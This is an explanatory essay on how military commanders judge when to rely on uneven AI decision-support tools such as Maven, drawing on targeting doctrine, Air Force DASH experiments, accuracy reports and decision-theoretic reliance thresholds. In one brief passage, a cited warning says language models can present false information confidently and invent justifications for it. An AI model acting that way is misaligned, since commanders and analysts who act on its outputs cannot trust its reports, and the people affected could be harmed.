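# How military commanders decide when to rely on AI tools whose performance is uneven

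## What does it mean for a commander to rely on an AI tool?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets in images, sort intelligence reports and draft plans. Most of these programs are decision support systems, which give a commander or staff information, predictions or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, picks and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. With a decision support system, a false identification does harm only if somebody acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Commanders therefore have to decide when to act on the output, when to check it first and when to ignore it. This is hard because the tools work well in some conditions and badly in others.

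A commander is the officer who holds authority over a force and answers for what it does. The commander sets objectives and priorities, states how much risk is acceptable, and approves targets. The staff prepares these decisions. In an American joint headquarters, an intelligence directorate steers the collection and analysis of information, an operations directorate plans and runs the fighting, and a military lawyer advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how troops may use force. Intelligence analysts study images, intercepted signals and reports to work out what is on the ground and where. Few senior commanders look at raw imagery themselves, so a commander who relies on an AI tool is usually relying on several people who have already relied on it.

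### One target, from detection to strike

Countries divide this work differently. The fullest public account is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the US services. It separates deliberate targeting, in which a staff plans attacks on known targets, from dynamic targeting, in which targets turn up during current operations and somebody has to decide quickly. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Much of the work now takes place in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining sensor data, AI detections and targeting work.

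Suppose a drone films a truck at the edge of a village, and the truck may be carrying a rocket launcher. In the find step, where AI is first used, an analyst judges whether the sighting is worth pursuing. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones collected more video than analysts could watch. Now a model scans the footage and marks whatever resembles a military object with a yellow box on a Maven user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Analysts are still responsible for checking the label. The truck may then go forward as a potential target, stay under observation, or be dropped from consideration, in which case the staff may put it on the no-strike list.

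To fix the target, the staff turns more sensors on the truck to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The doctrinal term for the result is positive identification, which can rest on visual recognition, electronic signals or other physical measurements. Software helps by overlaying the sensor feeds on one map. Someone then has to track the truck. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to locate and identify it again.

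Most of the judgement occurs in the step called "target". Operations officers check that the truck meets the commander's guidance, that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no other restriction protects it. The lawyer advises on the legal points. Other specialists choose a weapon and estimate collateral damage, the harm to civilians and civilian objects that the attack would cause. Maven can rank the available aircraft or launchers and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or refuses the attack. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also rule out deciding such a case "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". They wrote this about casualty estimates,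 but the rule also covers an AI score.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how Maven can send target data and fire orders straight to artillery units once a person has approved them. Identification continues up to and during the attack, since a family may walk up to the truck. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, also with some help from software, and recommend whether to strike again.

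An American exercise in the summer of 2020 involved nearly all of this on a small scale. At Fort Liberty in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers decided the program was right, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated a much more developed version. He boasted that a user could go from detection to a course of action (a plan that staff propose to a commander) to a strike "all from one system", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Staffs had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, which was slow but let more people see each detection, any of whom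 might have noticed a mistake.

In deliberate targeting, staff can use AI even earlier. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that nominates people as possible targets because their habits correlate with those of existing suspects. Such a tool influences which targets the staff sees. A commander who carefully reviews every name on the resulting list has still relied on the software to leave out the right people.

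### Image recognition, planning software and language models

Different kinds of AI tools fail in different ways. Image recognition models learn from labelled pictures to find and name objects, and they usually attach a confidence score, a number for how likely the output is to be right. Testers can count these models' errors because the questions have definite answers, such as whether a truck carries a launcher. The number of errors varies a lot with terrain, weather and the enemy's efforts to hide.

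Planning software takes quantities such as fuel, stocks, distances and available crews, and calculates or ranks ways of using them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a version that would keep a draft ammunition order always up to date, ready for a commander to review and send. Its weak point would be its input, because the forms units use to report their ammunition have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. If a stock figure is wrong, the order can send lorries to the wrong place even when the software calculates correctly.

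Staffs can use language models, which produce text, to summarise reports, answer questions about large collections of documents or suggest courses of action. Because these models have no single fixed task, it is difficult to tell from a test how well one will perform in its next use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that they can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it.

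Maven contains tools of all these kinds, so asking whether an officer trusts Maven is too coarse a question to be very useful. An officer may have good reason to rely on its map of friendly units but not on a language model's reading of what the enemy intends.

### Fielding a tool, authorising a use, accepting an output

The question of whether commanders "trust AI" often combines decisions that different people make at different times. One is whether a force should have a tool, which in the United States is mostly up to defence ministry officials and the heads of the services. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. In October the Marine Corps told organisations at every echelon to provide authorised personnel with Maven accounts, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps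 moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. A battalion commander who receives such a message does not decide whether the tool was ready.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that many American units are acquiring and trying out decision support systems on their own. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does little to regulate this. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends targets or ranks plans.

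Once a headquarters has an AI tool, the operational commander normally decides, with advice from the staff, which tasks it may do and under what conditions. A commander might let an image recognition model direct drones towards possible vehicles in open desert by day, but forbid the staff to nominate targets from its detections in a town. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system, that operators train and qualify on it, and that units renew their certification regularly. These recommendations do not show how many headquarters work this way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same principle to weapons, cautioning planners against assuming that a weapon's estimated effectiveness in one set of circumstances will hold in another.

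People also decide whether to rely on a single output, such as a yellow box on a screen, a ranked list or a paragraph of summary. The analyst on shift usually accepts or rejects it first, and a targeting officer may then review it. A commander who approves an attack based on the output also accepts it, knowingly or not. Each of them may have only minutes to decide.

A commander who decides in advance which uses of an AI tool to permit does much of the thinking while there is time for it. Otherwise, each analyst has to work out afresh how far to believe the tool, sometimes under time pressure, such as when a truck is about to drive off. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish a choice from the earlier choice of how to make it, and they class acting on an AI recommendation as a form of delegation. People often choose their method in advance to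 make the later decision easier.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a tool will do a given task well enough in given conditions. An analyst may trust a model to find tanks in the desert but not in snowy woodland. Reliance is what the person does with the output, which ranges from ignoring it, to checking it, to acting on it unchecked. An analyst who sends a second drone to look at the model's yellow box is relying on the model, but less than one who forwards the box unchecked.

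Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the tool is for the task and conditions at hand. If nine in ten of a model's detections are correct in open country but only five in ten in towns, an officer with calibrated trust expects roughly those rates in each place. People can trust a tool too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an operator reads the label "launcher" and overlooks the ladder that marks the truck as a fire engine. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative, as when a planner sees routing software make one bad mistake and goes back to planning convoys by hand, although the hand-made plans fail more often. Experiments on officers have found signs of both tendencies.

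Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. For example, a targeting officer who doubts a system's detections will still work with them every day if headquarters accepts strike requests only through that system. An officer may also trust a system without relying on it alone, as when they are quite sure that the software has identified a truck correctly but still wait for a second source because the rules of engagement require one.

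Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Probasco, who has studied the system closely, told DefenseScoop that it is growing because people like it. That may well be true, but the Pentagon was also pushing it out to all the commands, and a count of users doesn't show how many use it because they like it and how many because they were told to. It also doesn't show whether anyone acts on the detections without checking them.

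Experimenters usually call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. A simple way to measure the first part is to count how often people agree with the tool when it is right, but Raees and Papangelis object that this does not show why they agreed. Suppose a tool labels 100 vehicles and gets 90 right. One analyst accepts every label without looking at the vehicles. Another correctly identifies all 100 vehicles before glancing at the labels. Both agree with all 90 correct labels, so they score the same on this measure, but only the first would make more mistakes if the tool got worse. Experimenters can tell the two apart by also counting how often each accepts the ten wrong labels. Recording people's own answers before they see the tool's also helps. Most of the 22 experiments in the review allow this because they took people through the decision in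 steps, but nearly all of them used novices, so they provide little direct evidence about trained officers.

Benk and Sokol take the objection further. Nobody can say that trust is calibrated without knowing what the correct output was. That requirement is reasonable for the truck, which a patrol can inspect afterwards, but much less so for advice on which of three courses of action will make an enemy withdraw, because nobody learns how the two rejected plans would have gone. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is a useful aim where the problem is well defined. For a commander, calibration is therefore a better guide to using image recognition than to using a language model's advice on strategy.

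### Responsibility for the attack

A commander who orders an attack remains responsible for it, whatever the software advised. The law of war requires those who plan and decide on attacks to distinguish fighters from civilians, not to attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. A commander cannot hand these duties to a program. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made a similar point in a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

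Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, doubt that it is enough for a human to make the final decision. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that these systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. An officer who has a few seconds for each target and sees only what the software has put forward may approve an attack with little judgment of their own.

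The argument is serious, and it draws attention back to the commander's earlier decisions about permitted uses, checks, and the time each reviewer gets, but it does not make the software responsible. Lawyers generally assess an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, and a tool's known weaknesses are part of that information. If a vehicle labeled as a launcher turns out to have been a fire engine, investigators can ask what the commander knew about the model's record in villages, who looked at the label, and for how long.

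## How uneven is the performance of military AI tools?

The available numbers show military AI tools beating trained people in some conditions and doing much worse in others that look quite similar. Nearly all of these numbers are American, and armed forces rarely publish measurements of how well their tools work. The US Air Force has released some for planning software, from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software teams spend two weeks building and adjusting tools while military crews try them in a simulated battle. For image recognition, most published numbers come from officials' remarks or from journalists.

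### DASH-2: fast plans, some of them unworkable

The second experiment, in July 2025, dealt with a task called "match effectors", which means finding the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a control centre, do this job. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Captain Steven Mohan, who took part in the experiment, described the task as slow. A strike may need different weapons from two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Weather and the risk to civilians also affect the choice.

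Six companies and one Air Force software team watched crews do this without AI, which gave the human baseline. They then built tools that read incoming tasks and produced a ranked list of options. Battle managers often sat next to the developers during the 45-minute test runs and told them what was wrong.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiment, said that people needed about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave DefenseScoop a figure of only sixteen-fold. His figure may include the time people took to read the list and choose, though he did not say so. If it does, it is more useful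 to a headquarters, because producing plans in eight seconds saves little time if the staff then needs ten minutes to study them.

The accounts also differ on quality. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", but Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies.

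Both descriptions can be true. If people and software made mistakes equally often, some plans from both were unworkable. The press reports emphasized the crews' mistakes much less, and the official account didn't cover what an equal error rate means when the number of plans goes up thirtyfold. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of 300 options would be faulty. No crew will read 300 options in the middle of a battle, so the most important figure is how often the top two or three are valid, and none of these accounts includes it.

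Ohlund added that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, which suggests that most of the errors had one cause. A battle manager who forgets to account for cloud once may remember the next time, but software without a rule about cloud will repeat the mistake whenever the sky is overcast. The software could therefore average 70% while producing nearly perfect plans in clear weather and very poor ones in bad weather.

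Breaking Defense noted that such subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, would limit the problem by restricting AI to narrow uses. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can then still tell roughly what the results should look like. That seems right for choosing a weapon, at least if the operator knows it. But several battle managers in DASH-2 were unfamiliar with options from the Army, Navy and Space Force, so they were least able to check the tool's output in the cases where it helped them most. One said he lacked the training to make full use of those options.

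### DASH-3 and what "best tool" leaves out

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 and required longer plans. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

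Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and gave them an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The 48% is therefore a fair estimate of how well such people plan when problems are beyond their training, which does happen in war, but it is weak evidence of how well experienced planners do familiar work.

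People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile statistics. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The software retained all of it, but the company behind the 97% result had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to do that work, possibly again each time the guidance changed.

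The Air Force published a validity figure for only one of the competing tools, so the rest could have scored 95% or 50%. The Air Force also identified the best tool after seeing the results, while a commander has to use whichever tool the headquarters already has. The best tool's score tends to overstate its performance, because a top score usually includes some luck. Suppose six tools each had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and evaluators judged 30 plans from each. Over repeated evaluations, the highest of the six scores would average about 93%. The official comparison also compares the best tool with typical human performance and leaves out how the best crew did.

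The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. DASH-3 therefore provides little evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the invented or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce, but he said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

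Evaluators called a plan "valid" if it looked workable, but nobody could observe whether it would have beaten a real enemy. A valid plan may still need a lot of work, while a small change may be enough to fix a faulty one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. A commander would most like to know how good the crews' final choices were once they had the tools, but the published percentages cover only the software's proposals.

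Later experiments have not filled these gaps. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, which identified objects, matched weapons to them and then generated courses of action. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, but the article gave no figure for how many plans were valid. Linking tools makes such a figure more important, because a mistake early in the chain affects everything after it. If each of three tools is right nine times in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of the July 2026 experiment, contained no speed or validity figures. The 97% and 48% from 2025 are still the latest public comparison,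 and the tools have probably improved since.

### How well does Maven recognise objects?

Early reports on the accuracy of Maven's image recognition differ widely, but they may measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in late 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reported that more than half of the software's early detections were wrong. A model can correctly name most of the vehicles it is shown and still label many other things as vehicles, which lowers its precision, the share of its detections that are correct.

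Early Maven models drew a lot of such boxes. They labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, trees as people, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the same book. But during one live raid, the software detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had noticed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd who had walked into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. People remembered these cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how often Maven outperforms an analyst.

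The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Bloomberg's reporting in February 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, and analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. The review *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also struggled with snow in Ukraine, though the review gives no figure for this, and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

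An analyst who finds a larger share of the targets in each image than the software does may still find fewer targets overall. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images. If analysts have time for a tenth of the images and find 84% of the objects in them, they will find about 8% of all the objects, while software that scans every image at a 60% success rate will find 60%.

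*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre searched long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts about 1,000 false detections to reject.

No newer accuracy figures for Maven's image recognition are public. CSIS says Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, and cites an exercise series in which about 20 soldiers matched the output of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. That comparison measures speed and staffing, so it doesn't show how many detections were right. The models have very likely improved too. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the Americans had the software retrained overnight on images of the Russian tank column outside Kyiv. The 60% figure is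 probably out of date, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or in which conditions the models still fail.

### Why does performance change so much?

The most common cause of uneven performance is a difference between a tool's training data and the conditions in which people use it. An image recognition model learns which patterns of light, shape and texture went with each label in its training pictures. Some of those patterns come from the object, such as the outline of a turret, and others from its surroundings, such as the contrast between a dark figure and pale ground. If the ground turns green or the turret is missing, the model loses patterns it depended on.

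In December 2021, the Air Force described an experimental program whose accuracy fell when its input changed. The program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The testers had changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so the result does not show which change reduced accuracy more. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test.

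Developers of driverless cars can often fill gaps in their training images by collecting more pictures. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead images but very few from other angles, and they can't photograph a Chinese or Russian missile battery up close from every side. They also sometimes delete data they could use. When Maven's team wanted to train a model to find submarines, they discovered that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its patrol aircraft after every mission. Developers can make artificial images to fill the gaps, but these help only to the extent that they resemble what the sensor will capture.

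An enemy can also cause the difference on purpose. A crew that knows drones are looking for launchers can cover its launcher with a net, park it in a barn or put a wooden copy in a field. Defense One took Simpson's result as a warning about this kind of deception. If changing the viewing angle can reduce a program's accuracy to 25%, an opponent who learns which changes reduce accuracy has a good reason to make them. A program is therefore likely to be less accurate in war than in tests on vehicles that nobody tried to hide, and its accuracy may drop further as the enemy learns.

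Sensors can fail even when the model is good and the enemy does nothing. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on the lens of a small unmanned boat could interrupt the software's tracking of a ship. Maven's first models examined each video frame separately and sometimes recognised an object in one frame but not the next, so the boxes marking objects flickered on and off. Analysts in Somalia found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the software.

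Missing signals can be as harmful as blurred images. In 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both men on board. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a British inquiry found several causes, including the way the system classified targets, the rules for firing and the jet's failure to broadcast its identity. The Patriot system of that time was not a modern learning model, but its crew faced much the same problem because they had little time to check whether the system had classified the target correctly.

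Jamming or a broken radio link can cut software off from the distant servers it depends on, or leave it working with old positions. During DASH-2, the tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message, which has a similar effect because the software then plans without that information. A device can also restart with the wrong data. Manson recounts a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own location, and the strike hit the Americans who had called for it.

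One answer to jamming is to run the model on the drone. But a small drone has little room for computers, batteries and cooling, so engineers may have to use a smaller model, coarser images or fewer frames per second, any of which can reduce accuracy. Results from a large server therefore may not hold for the version on the drone. The US military tried to put Maven models that could recognise Chinese warships onto drones, and Manson told Bateman that the effort had gone poorly, partly because the models were inaccurate. They also arrived late and were hard to fit into different companies' drones, and some of the companies preferred their own models.

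Ukrainian manufacturers mostly use software to follow a target that a person has already chosen, which is easier than finding and identifying one. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. The operator can select a vehicle on a screen and let the software keep the drone pointed at it if jamming breaks the link over the last few hundred metres. The share of these drones that reach their targets shows how well the guidance works, but it gives a commander no evidence that the software can tell a launcher from a fire engine.

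Planning software has the added difficulty of predicting both physical events and human behaviour. How much fuel an aircraft needs, or whether an infrared sensor can see through cloud, follows stable rules. Developers who leave out such a rule can add it and test the result the same day, which is probably why Ohlund expected so much from one correction in DASH-2. Developers have no comparable rule for predicting whether an enemy battalion will surrender when it loses its supplies. Past cases are few and varied, and the enemy may change its behaviour once it sees the plan unfold. Manson points out that the United States badly misjudged the will to fight in Afghanistan before its withdrawal in 2021, even though it had far more information than a planning tool receives in an exercise.

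A course of action usually combines predictions about physical quantities, such as flight times, with predictions about how the enemy will respond. The flight times may be accurate to the minute while the enemy's predicted response is little more than a guess, and the software can show both in the same table. An officer would do well to check them separately.

### Why a confidence score can fail when it is most needed

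A tool's confidence scores don't always reveal these problems. Simpson's program was right about 25% of the time but, as he put it, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". An officer who believed the scores would have expected about 10 mistakes in 100 detections, but there would have been about 75.

The way many models calculate the score helps to explain this. The model first computes a raw score for each of its labels, then converts these into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a model has the labels launcher, lorry and tank, and gives them raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for a certain picture. The usual formula raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1. It then divides each result by the total of 58.3, so "launcher" receives 94%.

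The model has no label for a fire engine. If the long ladder on a fire engine's roof produces the same raw scores, the model will again report 94% for "launcher". The formula only compares the scores for launcher, lorry and tank, so the percentage doesn't account for the possibility that the object is none of the three, or that the picture is unlike anything in the training data.

Developers can adjust the confidence scores against results on test images until about nine in ten of the labels marked 90% are right. This works well as long as new images resemble the test images. When the sensor, the season or the enemy's camouflage changes, the adjustment may no longer fit, and the scores become least reliable when the officer most needs them. Some models give lower scores to unusual images, and developers can add a separate check for unusual inputs. These checks help, but they can miss a change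 that nobody thought to test.

A minimum score would probably not have helped with Simpson's program. If most of its scores were close to 90%, a rule to forward only detections above 80% would have let most of the wrong ones through. The new viewing angle would have been a better warning, and the staff could have known about it before the software analysed any pictures.

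## How accurate must a tool be for a given use?

How accurate a tool must be depends on what people will do with its output. A detector that is right about one vehicle in four may be good enough for deciding where a drone should look next, while one that is right nine times in ten may not be good enough for choosing what to bomb. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, part of the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), linked acceptable performance to a decision to accept some level of risk. Decision theory offers a simple way to work out how much accuracy a given risk requires.

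### The reliance threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an output is correct, for example that a vehicle labelled "launcher" really is one. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a correct output and *C* the harm from acting on a wrong one, each compared with ignoring the output. *B* and *C* must be in the same unit, but any unit will do, because only their ratio affects the answer.

An officer who acts has a chance *p* of gaining *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of losing *C*. On average, acting is therefore worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and ignoring the output is worth zero. Acting is the better choice when

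*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 50%. If a mistake does 19 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 95%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which is the same formula with *H*, the net harm of treating somebody who does not have the disease, in place of *C*. Their *B* is the difference in outcome between treating a sick patient and leaving that patient untreated, so it includes the damage the disease would have done. Likewise, a commander's *B* should include whatever a launcher would destroy if nobody acted.

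### Why a 95% accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose an image recognition model scans pictures of 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 949 of the 1,000 vehicles, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But only 18 of its 67 alerts are for launchers, a precision of 27%. Most alerts are false because the other vehicles are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the launchers. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since software that never flagged anything would score 98%.

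*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this problem the base-rate trap. The base rate, π, is the share of vehicles that are targets. If the model flags a share *s* of the targets and a share *q* of the other vehicles, its precision is π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*q*). In the example, that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%.

If half of the 1,000 vehicles had been launchers, the same model would have flagged 450 launchers and 25 other vehicles, and its precision would have been 95%. A test range might well have such a mix, because testers want plenty of launchers. A commander who hears that a detector had 95% precision in trials therefore needs to ask how common the targets were there and how common they are where the unit will use the detector.

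Now suppose the commander wants to send a drone to look at each flagged vehicle. Finding a launcher is worth 1, and a wasted flight is a loss of 0.25. The flights are worthwhile if the share of correct alerts is above a threshold of 0.25/1.25, or 20%, and here it is 27%. Over all 67 alerts, the commander gains 18 and loses 12.25.

For a strike, destroying a launcher is again worth 1, but a mistake may kill a fire crew or a family. If the commander counts each mistake as a loss of 19, the threshold is 95%. Striking all 67 vehicles would gain 18 from the launchers destroyed and lose 931 from the 49 mistakes. The list of alerts is therefore useless for choosing what to attack, though it is accurate enough for directing drones.

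### Missed launchers

Missing a target can be much worse than raising a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on analysts who watch computer networks for intruders, treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. An analyst should therefore escalate any alert with more than a 9% chance of being real. The same 9% threshold would apply to the drone if finding a launcher were worth 2.5, perhaps because the launcher was in range of a barracks.

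The threshold helps an officer decide what to do about an alert, but officers also rely on a detector when it raises no alert. A convoy commander may take a road because the software has flagged nothing along it. In the example, each of the 933 unflagged vehicles has only a 0.2% chance of being a launcher, but two launchers are among them. If the model has a 10% chance of missing each launcher, independent of the others, it will find all 20 only about 12% of the time. Even after officers have dealt with every alert, they therefore have only weak evidence that the area is safe.

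### Using only the best outputs

Confidence scores can help if correct outputs tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Suppose 17 of the 67 alerts have high scores and 12 of those (71%) are launchers, while only 6 of the 50 low-scoring alerts (12%) are. With a threshold of 20%, the commander should send drones only to the high-scoring alerts. That gains 12 from the launchers and loses 1.25 from the five false alerts, for a net value of 10.75, nearly twice the 5.75 from visiting every alert.

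The drawback is that the drones now find 12 of the 20 launchers instead of 18. If each find is worth 2.5, the threshold drops to 9% and the low-scoring alerts are also worth a flight. The best minimum score therefore changes with the mission, even if the software stays the same. CSET recommends that commanders prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change, and a minimum score is one setting they could adjust.

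For this purpose the scores need not be accurate as percentages. If the software marks its 17 best alerts "95%" when about 70% of such alerts are right, it is overconfident, but a staff that knows the real rate from experience can still use them. The scores are useless if right and wrong alerts get similar scores, because then every group is about 27% correct however the staff divides the list. Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, said in Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* that any information from a machine should come with a "confidence factor". That is good advice if someone has first tested whether the factor separates good outputs from bad ones. Even with a factor that does, the better group in the example is only about 70% correct, far below the 95% needed for a strike.

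### What is a check worth?

Suppose the drones visit all 67 flagged vehicles and rule out 47 of the 49 false alarms. Of the 20 candidates left, 18 are launchers, so *p* is now 0.9. Striking them without another check would still be a bad decision, because it would be worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 19), or −1.0 per vehicle.

The commander could instead have each candidate checked once more, perhaps by an aircraft with a different sensor. Let *k* be the cost of the check and *d* the share of wrong outputs that it catches. Checking first, and then striking whatever passes, is worth

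*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*C* − *k*.

If the check catches 80% of the mistakes but reduces the value by 0.2 per vehicle, the net value is 0.9 − 0.38 − 0.2, or 0.32 per vehicle. The check makes the strikes worthwhile because about 98% of the vehicles that pass it are launchers.

With these figures, if *p* is below about 83%, one check lets too many mistakes through, and the commander should leave the vehicle alone or look for much better evidence. Above about 98.7%, checking does more harm than good. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out the medical version of this rule in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. A doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat without testing when it is above a higher one, and test only in between.

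A check has value only if its result could change what somebody does. The National Academies give the example of an exercise test for heart disease that leaves the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. Many doctors would consider the test not worth doing for diagnosis, since the patient is likely to have the disease either way. Likewise, a headquarters wastes a flight if it sends a second drone to look at a truck it will strike whatever the drone shows.

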